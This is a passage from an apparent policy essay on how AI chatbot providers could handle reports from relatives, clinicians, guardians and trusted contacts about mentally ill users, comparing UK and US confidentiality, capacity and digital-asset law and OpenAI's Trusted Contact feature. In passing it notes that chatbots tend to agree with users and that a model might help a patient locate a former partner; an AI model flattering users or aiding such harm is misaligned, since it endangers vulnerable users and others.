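Paragraph 40 adds three conditions, and its footnote reminds doctors that patients can see their own records. The Medical Defence Union (MDU), which advises UK doctors on legal problems, illustrates the rules with a case in *Confidentiality and mental health*. A GP had prescribed an antidepressant to a man who was anxious that no one should find out he was unwell. A few days later, the man's wife left a message asking to speak to the GP about him.

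The GP had to consider whether his patient would see the conversation itself as a breach of trust, particularly if he had asked the GP not to listen to certain people. The man had asked for secrecy, but not for the GP to refuse his wife's calls. Patients differ in how they feel about such conversations. In *How to make carer involvement in mental health inpatient units happen*, a focus group study, one patient wanted to know whatever anyone said about them, while another could not have borne to be in the room. A request not to listen matters, but the doctor still has to use judgement, because a patient may make it when her husband is violent or when her growing paranoia is directed at the one person who noticed it.

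The GP also had to tell the wife at the start that he might need to pass on what she said, for example if it changed her husband's treatment. Some relatives will hang up when they hear this. But a doctor who promised to keep the call secret could end up changing a patient's treatment without being able to tell the patient why.

Doctors can easily reveal confidential information when they talk to relatives. The council warns them against confirming or denying a relative's impressions, and the MDU's adviser told the GP not to reveal even that he was seeing the husband. A remark such as "I'll look at his dose" would have revealed both the appointments and the medication. One patient in the focus groups arrived at a psychiatric emergency department by ambulance, unable to answer questions. The psychiatrist turned to the patient's partner and mentioned a past suicidal act that the patient had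 not wanted to share.

The council's general guidance, *Good medical practice*, required the GP to record the call if it could affect the man's care, and the man could ask to see that record. A doctor can usually withhold information that identifies another person as the source, unless that person agrees to its release or releasing it is reasonable without their agreement. Even if the relative's name is withheld, the man will know who called if the note describes what he drinks at home in the evening.

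The GP took the call, and the wife said her husband sometimes drank too much to go to work and that she worried about his driving and their children. She then came with him to his next appointment, where all three could discuss it. The MDU chose this case for teaching, so it illustrates how the rule should work but isn't evidence of how often it works that way.

### Listening under US law

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), enforced by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), is the main American privacy law for doctors. According to HHS's *What options do family members of an adult patient with mental illness*, HIPAA "in no way prevents" clinicians from listening to worried relatives and using what they learn to care for the patient.

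This is weaker than the British rule. The General Medical Council expects doctors to listen, whereas HHS only confirms that they may. An American psychiatrist who puts the phone down on a patient's mother breaks no federal privacy rule. (In California, as *Ewing* showed, a psychiatrist who does listen may take on a duty to act.)

American relatives can get more secrecy, however. A clinician who has promised a relative confidentiality may withhold what the relative said from the record the patient sees if it would probably reveal the source. A clinician in Texas could not safely make that promise. The Texas Legislature's *Health and Safety Code* bars a professional who releases a mental health record from deleting what another person said about the patient, or that person's identity. The professional can withhold a passage that would harm the patient's health, but must explain the refusal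 in writing and reconsider it whenever the patient asks again. AI providers have users under many such laws, so they should not promise secrecy to people who report on a user's condition.

Clinicians often misapply these rules. For *The duty of confidentiality during family involvement*, Hansson, Romøren and colleagues (2022) interviewed 75 clinicians and managers at Norwegian mental health centres that were trying to involve families more. One participant expected ten professionals to give ten different answers about what they could say. Some admitted using confidentiality as an excuse to avoid demanding situations. Hem, Molewijk and colleagues (2023) reviewed 12 studies for *Patients with severe mental illness and the ethical challenges related to confidentiality* and also described clinicians using confidentiality as a "smokescreen". In one of those studies, relatives who felt shut out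 did not pass on vital information about the patient.

Most of this research concerns what staff tell families, so it doesn't show how many staff refuse to listen to them. But if trained clinicians confuse sharing information with listening, a support agent following a privacy script at an AI company probably will too.

### When a clinician may write to a provider

Medical confidentiality does not stop relatives from writing to an AI company about what they have seen. The same is true of a nurse who writes about her own brother, provided she takes nothing from his medical records. A psychiatrist who writes to OpenAI about a patient discloses confidential information, even if the letter reveals only that the person is a patient.

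*New GMC Confidentiality guidance* (Birch, 2017) lists four situations in which a UK doctor may disclose patient information: the patient consents, the patient lacks capacity and disclosure is in their best interests, the law requires it, or the public interest justifies it. Legal requirements concern matters such as court orders, infectious diseases and terrorism, so they are unlikely to cover a letter to a chatbot company.

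Consent is the simplest route to disclosure. In the UK it would have to be explicit, because implied consent covers only the patient's own care and local clinical audits. Patients can give explicit consent orally or in writing, according to the General Medical Council's *Disclosing patients' personal information*. An American psychiatrist would normally need a signed authorisation.

If a UK patient refuses consent to disclosure, or the doctor cannot safely ask for it, the public interest test in paragraphs 63 to 70 of the council's guidance applies. The doctor may disclose if silence could expose other people to death or serious harm, and if the benefit outweighs both the patient's and the public's interest in confidentiality. The public has an interest because people may avoid doctors they don't trust to keep information private. The doctor must also consider how disclosure could harm the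 patient and whether a less intrusive step would work. If disclosure is justified, the doctor should promptly inform "an appropriate person or authority", reveal no more than necessary and record the reasons. The doctor should also tell the patient, unless that is unsafe or impracticable.

A danger only to the patient rarely meets this test. The General Medical Council's *Disclosures for the protection of patients and others* says doctors should usually respect a refusal of disclosure by an adult with capacity, even if it leaves that person at risk of death.

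The American exception is section 164.512(j) of the federal privacy regulations, available in the eCFR, the government's online edition. A clinician may disclose on a good-faith belief that two things are true:

- the disclosure is necessary to avert or reduce a threat to anyone's health or safety that is both serious and imminent
- the recipient is reasonably able to prevent or lessen that threat

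The American exception applies even when the person in danger is the patient, so it covers a suicidal adult who refuses consent, which the British test usually does not. But the American exception requires the threat to be "imminent", a word that does not appear in the British test.

The regulation presumes that a clinician acted in good faith if they relied on actual knowledge or on a credible account from someone with apparent knowledge. In a letter to clinicians, HHS gave a family member's report as an example of such an account. So a psychiatrist, who was always free to listen to a relative's phone call, can later rely on that call as grounds for a disclosure. According to *What constitutes a “serious and imminent” threat*, HHS would not second-guess a clinician's good-faith belief that a threat meets the standard.

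State law can be stricter than HIPAA, and HIPAA does not override it. In an emergency, a Texas professional may disclose without consent only to medical, mental health or law enforcement personnel. Public.Law's *Tex. Occ. Code Section 159.004* has the same list for physicians. A bill in the Texas Legislature would have allowed disclosure to anyone reasonably able to prevent the threat, but the current statute still limits disclosure to the listed personnel. A psychiatrist in Houston who wrote to OpenAI without the patient's consent would therefore probably break state law, even in an emergency where HIPAA would allow it.

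### Whether an AI provider can lessen the threat

In states without such a list, a psychiatrist would have to decide whether OpenAI or xAI is "reasonably able" to lessen the threat. HHS's *HIPAA Privacy Rule and Sharing Information Related to Mental Health* gives police, relatives, school administrators and a patient's roommate as examples, but no technology company. The examples are not exhaustive, though, and an AI company controls the user's account and can search the chats for a target's name.

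Driving offers the closest medical precedent. UK doctors can report a patient who is unfit to drive to the DVLA, the agency that issues driving licences, which cannot treat the patient but can take away their licence. An AI provider also controls access to something that may be dangerous for someone who is ill to use. But someone who loses a ChatGPT account can lawfully open an account with another provider, whereas driving without a licence is an offence. The chatbot also may not be the source of the danger, as the car is when a manic person drives.

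In UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, the psychiatrist Sarma suggests that heavy chatbot use could be a symptom of illness, like the many showers one patient takes when becoming manic. If so, closing the account would do little to treat the illness.

The requirement that the disclosure be *necessary* may be a bigger obstacle. If a patient is about to hurt someone, emergency responders can intervene faster than an AI company can. A psychiatrist quoted in Michigan Medicine's *AI chatbots spark mental health concerns, including psychosis risk* recommends calling 911, a local crisis team or psychiatric emergency services. A message to a company's support address can't replace that call, but it could become necessary if the conversations themselves were part of the threat, for example if the model were helping a patient find out where his former partner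 lives.

The psychiatrist also needs a basis for believing that the provider would act in time. Few psychiatrists can know what OpenAI does with an outside report, so for now the belief that a provider will lessen an *imminent* threat is mostly a hope. A provider could fix this by publishing who reads clinicians' messages, how quickly, and what those staff can do to a user's account. A psychiatrist could then arguably rely on that information as a credible statement from someone with knowledge.

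### A manic patient who talks to a chatbot all night

Suppose a psychiatrist treats a woman with bipolar disorder who has become manic. She sleeps two hours a night and spends the rest of the night on ChatGPT, planning a company that she thinks will make her a billionaire. Her husband calls the clinic. The psychiatrist can listen to him, after warning him that his wife may have to be told what he says, and can ask her about the chatbot at her next appointment. Thomas Pollak, a psychiatrist at King's College London, told TIME that clinicians should ask patients with a history of psychosis or related conditions about their AI use to help prevent relapse.

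**With her consent**, the psychiatrist can tell OpenAI whatever she has agreed to share, and a useful letter needs to disclose very little. It could give the email address on her account, say that she is unwell and losing sleep, and ask OpenAI to keep the account open but stop the model from encouraging all-night work for the next month. It can leave out her diagnosis, medication and history. HIPAA would not normally govern what OpenAI did with the letter, and she should know that before she signs. She could also send the message herself with the psychiatrist beside her, in which case the psychiatrist would disclose nothing. Her consent is valid only if she has the capacity to give it, and mania can take away that capacity for some decisions but not others.

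**Without her consent**, and with nobody in serious danger, the psychiatrist may not tell OpenAI anything about her in either country. Even asking whether she has an account could reveal that she is a patient. The psychiatrist can encourage her to reconsider, treat the mania, and ask OpenAI general questions without identifying anyone. The psychiatrist can also give her husband general information, for example that losing sleep can make mania worse. He may still write to OpenAI about the nights he has watched her spend at the screen. But the psychiatrist cannot draft his letter from her file, because that would disclose its contents to him.

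If the patient is too ill to decide for herself, HIPAA allows her psychiatrist to share relevant information, in her best interests, with relatives, friends and others involved in her care. HHS expects the psychiatrist to be reasonably sure that she asked for a person's involvement if that person is not a friend or relative. These rules would usually allow the psychiatrist to talk to her husband but not to write to OpenAI.

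A psychiatrist might argue that the letter is part of coordinating her treatment, which HIPAA permits without her signed authorization. HHS accepts that argument for some social services, such as a housing agency for a homeless patient. The argument would be weak for a company that provides her with neither care nor social support. A UK doctor would have to consider whether disclosure was of overall benefit to her, and whether the decision could wait until she recovered.

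**In an emergency**, the psychiatrist is freer to disclose information but has less reason to contact OpenAI first. Suppose the patient says that an investor stole her idea and that she is driving to his home tonight to hurt him. The psychiatrist may alert the police in either country, and may warn the investor if that would help protect him. A message to OpenAI as well might be justified if the patient had been using ChatGPT to find his address. It should identify the account, describe the threat in a sentence and specify what needs to stop.

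If she threatens only herself, the American exception still applies, but a UK doctor would usually have to respect her refusal. If she lacks capacity and is at risk of serious harm, the UK doctor must promptly tell an appropriate person or authority, unless doing so would not benefit her overall. That would more naturally be a crisis team than a chatbot company.

A provider should therefore expect few reports from treating clinicians, who are best able to recognise mania, unless the patient agrees. Relatives are free to report but can seldom diagnose it. It would be sensible for the provider to give clinicians a separate form that requires proof of consent, and to ask relatives what they have seen rather than what illness they suspect.

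### Whether a provider should adopt the listening rule

The General Medical Council wrote its rule for people who look after patients, but OpenAI's reviewers have no professional duty to a user's health and no care team to call on.

Some AI products have a care team. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) describes a coaching chatbot that therapists' clients use between sessions. A second model monitors every conversation. If it detects a serious safety concern, the system pauses the conversation, displays crisis resources and notifies the client's therapist. A client's worried mother could ring that therapist, who knows her son, can read the conversation and will see him again. If her son uses ChatGPT instead, her message reaches a stranger, though one who may have access to more of his words than any doctor has heard.

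This difference is a reason not to apply the rule to AI companies. The council wants doctors to listen because the information might help them care for the patient. A company that provides no care has less use for it, and may end up holding little more than a family's opinions about someone's sanity. Patients expect doctors to keep notes on their health, but someone who uses ChatGPT for spreadsheets does not expect OpenAI to hold a letter from an ex-wife. Doctors also answer to a professional regulator if they misuse such a letter, and content reviewers do not.

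Reports from relatives could also damage a user's trust. According to *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots*, users can form a bond with a chatbot similar to the one between patient and therapist. A user who learned that the company had been hearing from his mother might feel betrayed, and would have no next appointment at which to repair the damage. The psychiatrist quoted by Michigan Medicine warns that people with a developing psychosis sometimes feel that their families are against them, and the mother's reports would give this user some evidence for that belief.

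A provider would also find it harder than a doctor to avoid revealing anything to the person who made the report. A doctor can listen to a relative without disclosing anything, then raise the subject tactfully with the patient a week later. If a controlling husband reports his wife and the model's replies become more cautious that evening, he may see over her shoulder that his report had an effect.

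These are reasons to handle a report carefully, but none makes reading one a breach of confidentiality. UK government debt collectors, who have no care team either, already follow a version of the listening rule. The Government Debt Management Function's *Debt Management Vulnerability Toolkit for frontline debt management staff V2*, updated in March 2025, includes a procedure for calls from carers and other third parties. Staff first check whether the caller has authority to act for the customer. If not, they explain why they can't discuss the account, but they still listen. They ask why the customer can't speak for themselves, record the caller's observations as unverified, and say how long they will keep them on file during checks. A colleague may then contact the customer to check whether there is a problem. The toolkit gives no evidence of how well this works, but it is a practical model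 for listening without a clinician.

This procedure would suit an AI provider better than the doctor's version, because it treats a relative's statement as a claim to check and limits how long staff keep it. The provider would need to change the last step by usually looking at the conversations before contacting the user, since "your mother is worried about you" could do harm if the user thinks she is part of a plot. With that change, the case for listening is stronger than the case against, because the provider can read a mother's message without revealing anything about her son, and the message may contain the one fact needed to make sense of his conversations.

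The exceptions that let doctors disclose information apply much less well to AI providers. HHS defers to clinicians about serious and imminent threats because it trusts their professional judgement. A provider's reviewer who has read a letter and some chats has no comparable training and has never met the user. Being similar to a doctor in some ways is therefore not enough to justify a provider telling someone else about a user's health.

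## When a guardian or attorney can act for a user

A wife is free to tell OpenAI about her husband's sleepless nights, but she usually can't have his account closed, because being next of kin gives her no general power over another adult's accounts. If a court has to choose someone to make his decisions, it doesn't have to choose her, as The Gazette's *What legal rights does your next of kin have?* explains for England.

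She would need one of two kinds of authority. Her husband may have signed a *power of attorney*, a document authorising someone else to act for him. That person is his *attorney*, who is often a relative and need not be a lawyer. Otherwise, a court can appoint a *guardian* to decide for an adult who lacks *capacity*, the legal ability to make a particular decision when it must be made. English courts call this person a deputy, and many American courts call a guardian who manages property a conservator.

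Without either kind of authority, she can give the provider evidence about her husband, but it can't treat her as speaking for him.

### When an adult lacks capacity

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* presumes that every adult can make their own decisions. Anyone who believes a person lacks capacity has to establish it, and an unwise decision is not proof. They must also first take all practicable steps to help the person decide.

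Under section 2 of the Act, the person must have an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, which can be temporary. A court decides on the balance of probabilities, and a diagnosis or odd behaviour is not enough by itself. Under section 3, the impairment must also leave the person unable to do at least one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision.

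Capacity is specific to one decision at one time. A man in a manic episode may be able to cancel a subscription but unable to weigh up whether to invest his savings in a company a chatbot has praised. After a month of treatment, he may be able to do both. Likewise, the finding that Doe's former boyfriend was incompetent to stand trial concerned only his ability to take part in a prosecution and gave nobody authority over his ChatGPT account.

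The closest English precedent for chatbots is probably *Re A*, a 2019 case about a 21-year-old man with a learning disability who had been sending intimate pictures of himself online. The Court of Protection, which handles capacity cases, assessed his capacity to decide about using the internet and social media separately from his capacity to decide about his care or about seeing people in person. It found that he lacked capacity to decide about internet use and approved limits on his access.

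A similar test for chatbot users might be whether they can understand that the model is software, can be wrong and tends to agree with people. Jim, who believed that Grok was alive, would not fail such a test for that belief alone, since plenty of healthy people hold strange beliefs about chatbots. An assessor would have to find that illness had left him unable to weigh the possibility that he was wrong.

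A provider's reviewers can't establish from a chat log that a user lacks capacity. They can see a strange belief, but they can't sit down with the user, explain the facts and try again the next morning, as the English rules require. They should therefore avoid making that finding, and they rarely need it, because the provider can make its model more careful without it.

### How a US court appoints a guardian

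In the United States, guardianship law varies by state. Usually a relative or public agency files a petition explaining what the person can't manage and which powers a guardian would need. The court notifies the person, gathers medical evidence, often appoints a lawyer or investigator, and holds a hearing. Most states require clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the English balance of probabilities.

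A guardian has only the powers the judge grants. Under a limited guardianship, for example, a guardian might control a man's investments while the man keeps control of his phone and everyday spending. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts legislation for states to adopt, published a model guardianship law in 2017. Under that model, a court should not appoint a guardian if a less restrictive arrangement would meet the person's needs.

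A provider that receives guardianship papers has to read the order itself to see which powers it grants. A court may put a daughter in charge of her father's housing and medical care without giving her authority over his property. She is his guardian, but American law on digital accounts gives rights only to guardians who manage property.

### What the digital assets act allows

According to Trust & Will's guide, most US states have enacted a version of the Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act* (2015). A *fiduciary* is someone with a legal duty to act in another person's interests. The act covers attorneys and guardians who manage property, as well as executors and trustees. It gives no rights to relatives or friends who have none of these roles.

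The act separates the *content* of a user's messages from the *catalogue*, a log of the people the user communicated with, their electronic addresses, and the dates and times. Unless the user left other instructions while well, or a court orders otherwise, these rules apply:

| Request | Attorney | Guardian who manages property |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue and other records, without message content | Yes, even under a general power | Yes, if a court has granted authority over digital assets |
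| Message content | Only if the power of attorney expressly covers it | No, if the guardianship order is the only basis |
| Suspending the account | No express right to ask | May ask, for good cause |
| Closing the account | May ask, if the power gives authority over the account | May ask, with the court order |

An attorney who wants records must send a written request, a copy of the power of attorney, and a statement under penalty of perjury that the power is in effect. A guardian must send a written request and a copy of the court order, certified in states that certify such documents. The provider can ask either for a username or other evidence that the account belongs to the user.

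A guardian gets less access to a user's messages than an attorney whom the user chose and authorized in writing to read them, because the guardian's authority comes from a judge. The Uniform Law Commission explains in its official comments that a person under guardianship may still have some right to privacy in their communications.

The act does not define the "good cause" that a guardian needs for a suspension. A guardian might have a credible case if the user is sending his savings to a fraudster through the account, or if his doctor has documented that the conversations are making a psychosis worse. A guardian who is only embarrassed by her father's attachment to a chatbot should not succeed. Guardians and attorneys also owe the user duties of care and loyalty, so any request has to serve the user.

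The options don't suit chatbots very well. An attorney can ask for an account to be closed, but the act gives her no express right to request the milder step of suspension. Neither an attorney nor a guardian has a right to ask for a more cautious model, though a provider could offer one voluntarily.

Providers get several protections in return. They may tell the user about the request, and they may insist on a court order confirming that the account belongs to the user and that he gave any consent needed for disclosure. If they comply in good faith, they are immune from liability. They may also refuse if they know that someone has lawfully accessed the account since the request arrived.

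That last protection makes sense when an account's owner is dead or in a coma, because a recent login then suggests that somebody already has legitimate access. But the user's own logins would presumably count too. A provider could then refuse almost any request about a person who can't stop talking to its chatbot, since he will probably log in again within hours.

### Whether a chatbot conversation counts as a message

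The Uniform Law Commission approved the act seven years before ChatGPT appeared, and no reform from 2025 or 2026 appears to deal with attorneys' or guardians' access to AI accounts. Much of the act still fits these accounts easily. It defines a *digital asset* as any electronic record in which a person has a right or interest, and the official comments extend this to types of record "yet to be invented". A saved conversation qualifies, and the company storing it is a *custodian* under the act.

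A conversation with a model is less certain to count as the content of an electronic communication. The act's definitions come from the federal law that protects stored messages, including the Stored Communications Act. The official comments give email, texts, instant messages and other communications "between private parties" as examples, and a chatbot is not a party in the ordinary sense.

In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that both the user's prompts and the model's replies are protected content. For more than 20 years, courts have treated the data passing between a browser and a website as electronic communications, even though only a computer is at the other end. Federal agents also cited the Stored Communications Act in applying for a warrant to search an OpenAI user's data, although Pfefferkorn concedes that the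 wording may have come from a standard template.

Other lawyers tend to take the same view. A panel described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* agreed that the federal statute probably covers many AI chatbots. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* applies the statute's general ban on disclosing message content to companies that provide generative AI. A court could still disagree with these lawyers.

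If a user's conversations are classified as message content, his daughter can read them only if the power of attorney he gave her expressly covers such content. Otherwise they count as other digital assets, which she can get by default under a general power. A provider that argued in court that federal privacy law did not cover its chatbot might therefore give anyone who holds a user's general power of attorney access to that user's most personal conversations.

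The catalogue fits chatbots poorly in either case. For email, it shows whom a user has been writing to, but for a chatbot it might list only the provider's name with dates and times. Even from those times, a daughter could learn that her father is awake at four every morning. The catalogue should omit chat titles, because a title such as "Violence list expansion" reveals what the conversation was about.

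A daughter in England may find it easier to get the conversations themselves. UK law gives people a right to copies of the personal information organisations hold about them, and someone else can use this right on their behalf. The ICO's *Right of access* (2025), guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, includes an example in which a building society must refuse a customer's daughter until she produces her mother's written authority, even though the staff know them both. But an organisation may reasonably assume that an attorney or guardian with powers over someone's property and affairs has this authority.

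If the information is particularly sensitive, the organisation can contact the person first, and must send the material directly to them if they prefer. If they don't respond, the ICO says the organisation should normally send it to the attorney. A user who is too ill to answer could therefore lose the privacy of his chats. AI providers should contact the person first in nearly every case, because someone who signed a form about his bank accounts years ago probably wasn't thinking about his conversations with a chatbot.

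### A daughter asks to close her father's account

Suppose a 74-year-old widower in Oregon spends most nights on ChatGPT discussing an engine he has invented. He has paid a patent agency $9,000. Some years ago, he signed a general power of attorney that lets his daughter manage his finances. She emails a copy to OpenAI and asks the company to close her father's account.

OpenAI's published procedures don't fit her situation. According to OpenAI's *Deleting your ChatGPT account*, a person who can't sign in has to verify the email address or phone number linked to the account, or ask for a review of who owns it. The page has instructions for relatives of a user who has died but none for the attorney or guardian of a living one. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), an authorised agent can make some requests with proof such as signed permission, but OpenAI may also require the user to verify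 his own identity, which a father who objects to the request won't do.

The software company Mozilla has a simpler policy. Its *Deceased incapacitated account management FAQ* invites people acting for an incapacitated user to email a request with a power of attorney or appointment papers. OpenAI could easily add a similar page. In the meantime, Oregon's version of the digital assets act applies, and the Oregon State Bar (2025) gives the deadline for disclosing records as 60 days.

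The provider should first check that the power of attorney is genuine and in force. The father may have revoked it, or it may take effect only if he loses capacity. A court can later cancel even a properly completed document. Rose (2026) reports in *Fraudster turned will writer "should not have certified LPAs"* that the Court of Protection cancelled six powers of attorney because a convicted fraudster had certified them.

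The provider then has to work out what the document covers. A power over the father's finances should let the daughter cancel his paid subscription. Closing the account is harder to justify, because it would mainly affect what he can read and discuss at night. She could argue that the account is a contract and that a general power covers his contracts. But the document must give her authority over the account, and a cautious provider could reasonably ask for clearer wording or a court order.

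The father's own wishes matter most. The power of attorney he signed lets his daughter act for him, but he kept the right to act for himself. If he still has capacity, he can overrule her or cancel the power. OpenAI should send him a short, neutral notice that someone holding a power of attorney has asked to close his account, and ask whether he agrees. The notice shouldn't mention his health. If he logs in and refuses, OpenAI should leave the account open, which the act allows.

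OpenAI's rules add a practical reason to say no. Deletion is permanent, and the company normally erases the data within 30 days, so the daughter would destroy the record of what ChatGPT told her father about the engine, which his doctor or a lawyer might need. He could still use ChatGPT the same evening without signing in, and after the 30 days he could open a new account with the same email address.

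OpenAI could still stop the subscription payments, explain which documents would support a stronger request, and treat the rest of her message as a report about his health. It shouldn't send her his conversations, because her general power of attorney doesn't expressly cover them.

The answer might well be yes for a different father, such as a man with advanced dementia who has not opened ChatGPT in months and whose daughter wants to tidy up his affairs. The act works best when nobody is using the account and nobody objects.

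### The objection from disability rights

Many disability advocates would object to a request even if its paperwork were in order. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life, and requires governments to give them the support they need to use that capacity. In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention concluded that countries should replace guardianship, in which someone else decides, with supported decision-making.

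With this kind of support, a person chooses others to help them understand and communicate a decision, but still makes it themselves. The widower's daughter might sit with him, read a few conversations he is willing to share, and ask an engineer to look at the design. He might then agree to turn off the chatbot's memory or stop using it after midnight. In 2015 Texas became the first US state to recognise formal agreements of this kind, and many states have followed.

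The committee's position is not settled law. Canada and Australia ratified the convention on the understanding that it allows others to make some decisions on a person's behalf. Britain has ratified it but kept the Mental Capacity Act, while the United States has signed it without ratifying. Still, providers can recognise the risk of treating a guardian's wishes as the user's own without accepting the committee's whole argument.

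Some guardians and attorneys do abuse their position. In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates public programmes for Congress, examined 20 closed cases and found that guardians had stolen or improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 people. In Britain, complaints of financial misconduct by attorneys have reached a record of almost 12,000, according to Professional Adviser's *Advisers urged to remain 'alert' as LPA financial misconduct complaints rise* (2026).

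Neither figure shows how common abuse is. The American investigators chose cases where abuse had occurred, and the British complaints are allegations that should be compared with the millions of registered powers of attorney. But both figures concern people who would have the right papers, so more thorough document checks would not have exposed most of them.

Abuse can extend to private communications too. The singer Britney Spears lived under a court-ordered conservatorship in California for 13 years, until a judge ended it in 2021. That year, a former employee of a security firm that worked for her father told The New York Times that the firm had secretly monitored her phone, including her text messages. Someone in that position might ask a chatbot how to challenge the arrangement. If the provider closed the account at the guardian's request, the user could lose one of the few sources of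 advice that the guardian did not control.

A provider should therefore ask a guardian for specific reasons and check them against the user's conversations before suspending an account. It should also hear from the user unless contacting him would be dangerous. If the conversations show that he is trying to find a lawyer to end the guardianship, the provider should be very reluctant to act without a judge's explicit approval.

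### When a court would be too slow

The reply is that some people need protection before anyone can organise support or a hearing. Supported decision-making works only if the user accepts help, and a man who thinks his family is plotting against him will not choose his sister as a supporter. By the time he accepts help again, he may have spent his savings or hurt someone.

Guardianship is also often too slow for such a crisis. Jim, for example, became severely ill within weeks. American courts can appoint temporary guardians in emergencies, sometimes within days, but a provider may then take up to 60 days, the act's suggested deadline, to respond to the guardian. The patient described by Pierre and colleagues was admitted to hospital and discharged within seven days.

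That argument strongly supports letting someone act quickly, but only weakly supports giving a worried relative a guardian's powers without a hearing. A provider already controls its own service, so if a report and the user's conversations both point to serious danger, it can limit the account for a few days under its terms without deciding that the user lacks capacity or that his sister speaks for him. A guardian's authority becomes more useful later, for instance if the family wants the limit to last for months and the user is still too ill to agree or object.

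## Contacts and instructions a user chooses in advance

A user who is still well can settle many of these questions before a crisis, without going to court. She can name a *trusted contact*, someone for the provider to tell or consult in a crisis, and write an *advance instruction* about what should happen if she becomes ill.

When a guardian asks a provider to close an account, the provider has to weigh the user's wishes against somebody else's judgement. An advance instruction lets it weigh them against the user's own earlier judgement instead, which is much easier to justify. If a woman who has been manic twice asks OpenAI to listen to her sister next time, OpenAI doesn't have to guess whether she would want that or would prefer it to listen to her mother, and protecting her in the next episode also respects a choice she made.

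Some conflict remains, because she can agree only to what she foresees and may reject the whole arrangement once she is ill.

### How OpenAI's Trusted Contact works

OpenAI started rolling out Trusted Contact, an optional feature for adult ChatGPT users, on 7 May 2026. It extends the alerts that parents of teenage users can receive, except that an adult chooses who gets the alert. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and the help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, it works like this:

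1. The user names one adult in ChatGPT's settings and gives an email address, and preferably a phone number too.
2. That person gets an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept it. The feature stays off until they do.
3. Software monitors the user's conversations for talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern.
4. If the software flags a conversation, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact first, and suggests ways to start that conversation.
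5. A small team of trained reviewers assesses the situation. OpenAI aims to finish this within an hour.
6. If the reviewers share the concern, ChatGPT sends the contact a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or in the app.

The message tells the contact that the user discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern, and asks them to check in. It contains no transcripts or details of the chat. OpenAI also promises that unless it warns the user, no reviewer will see the conversation and the contact will not be notified. The warning gives the user a chance to call the contact herself, though she could also use the time to remove the contact.

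It is hard to judge how well the feature works. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson cited "good adoption" but gave no numbers. OpenAI concedes that an alert may not reflect what the user is going through, but has not published how often that happens.

The one-hour target could become difficult to meet. OpenAI estimates that roughly 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning. If one in a hundred of them had named a contact, reviewers might have to assess 12,000 people a week, or about 70 an hour, day and night.

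No other major chatbot provider appears to offer an equivalent.

### Alerts go out, but reports don't come in

Trusted Contact carries information only from OpenAI to the contact. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* sensibly advises a contact who receives an alert to ask plainly about suicide, help the person reach a helpline, try someone else if the person doesn't answer, and call the emergency services if the danger is immediate. It gives the contact no way to tell OpenAI what they then learn. A contact can give up the role by writing to OpenAI Support, and removal may take up to a week, according to *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact*.

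A man might get an alert about his sister, phone her, and hear that she has given away her dog and bought a large quantity of pills. He should call an ambulance, as OpenAI advises. But if she sends the paramedics away and goes back to ChatGPT that night, the model will have no information about the dog or the pills unless she mentions them.

OpenAI could easily let her brother reply to the alert, since it already has his address and knows that she chose him. It should ask her about this separately, because she agreed that OpenAI could alert him, but not that what he says could change how the model treats her.

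The feature is also limited to suicide, so a user like Jim would trigger no alert unless he talked about killing himself.

### The trusted contact at a brokerage

Since February 2018, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms, has required them to make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact for each individual customer's account. A customer can decline and still open the account. Under FINRA's Rule 4512, information can pass both ways, since the firm may approach the contact about possible financial exploitation and may also ask about the customer's health or whether anyone holds a power of attorney. The contact gets no power to trade or withdraw money.

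If a retired teacher suddenly asks to wire his savings abroad, his broker can call his daughter, who may know that he has fallen in love with someone he has never met. A companion rule, Rule 2165, lets the firm delay the payment if it reasonably believes that someone is exploiting him. The rule covers customers aged 65 or over and younger adults who can't protect their own interests because of an impairment. The first delay can last up to 15 business days while the firm investigates, and the rule limits any extension.

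The daughter provides information, but the firm makes the decision. AI providers could copy that arrangement and the fixed time limit fairly easily, but their decisions would be harder. A broker looks for a particular kind of wrongdoing and can often trace where the money is going, while a chatbot company would have to judge whether someone's behaviour fits an illness.

### What happened when psychiatric patients planned ahead

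Psychiatry has more experience with planning for illness. In a *psychiatric advance directive*, a person who is well records which treatments they would want or refuse in a later crisis, and often whom staff should call.

Trials of plans that psychiatric patients make in advance have had mixed results. In southern England, Claire Henderson and colleagues (2004) helped 80 patients with psychosis or bipolar disorder agree a crisis plan with their clinicians. Over 15 months, 13% of them were admitted or treated compulsorily, compared with 27% of 80 patients without a plan. Graham Thornicroft and colleagues (2013) then ran a larger English trial, with 569 patients, and found almost no difference between those with a plan (18%) and those without (20%). In France, Aurélie Tinland and colleagues (2022) had peer workers, who had experienced mental illness themselves, help patients write directives.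 In the following year, 27% of those patients were admitted compulsorily, compared with 40% of the others.

How staff handled the plans may explain part of the difference. Thornicroft's team found that some clinicians had held the planning meeting as part of a routine review and paid little attention to what the patient wanted. A provider could make the same mistake by offering a form that its reviewers never open. None of these trials involved a chatbot, and compulsory admission is a very different outcome from a limit on an account. The trials therefore support the general idea of planning ahead more than any particular design.

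A *self-binding directive* goes further, because the person asks clinicians to treat them in a future episode even if they refuse at the time. It is also called a Ulysses contract, after Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his later orders. Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) analysed written answers from 565 people with bipolar disorder in the UK, of whom 82% supported the idea. Most supporters explained that illness distorts their thinking. Another 12% rejected it, some because they considered their thinking valid even when unwell.

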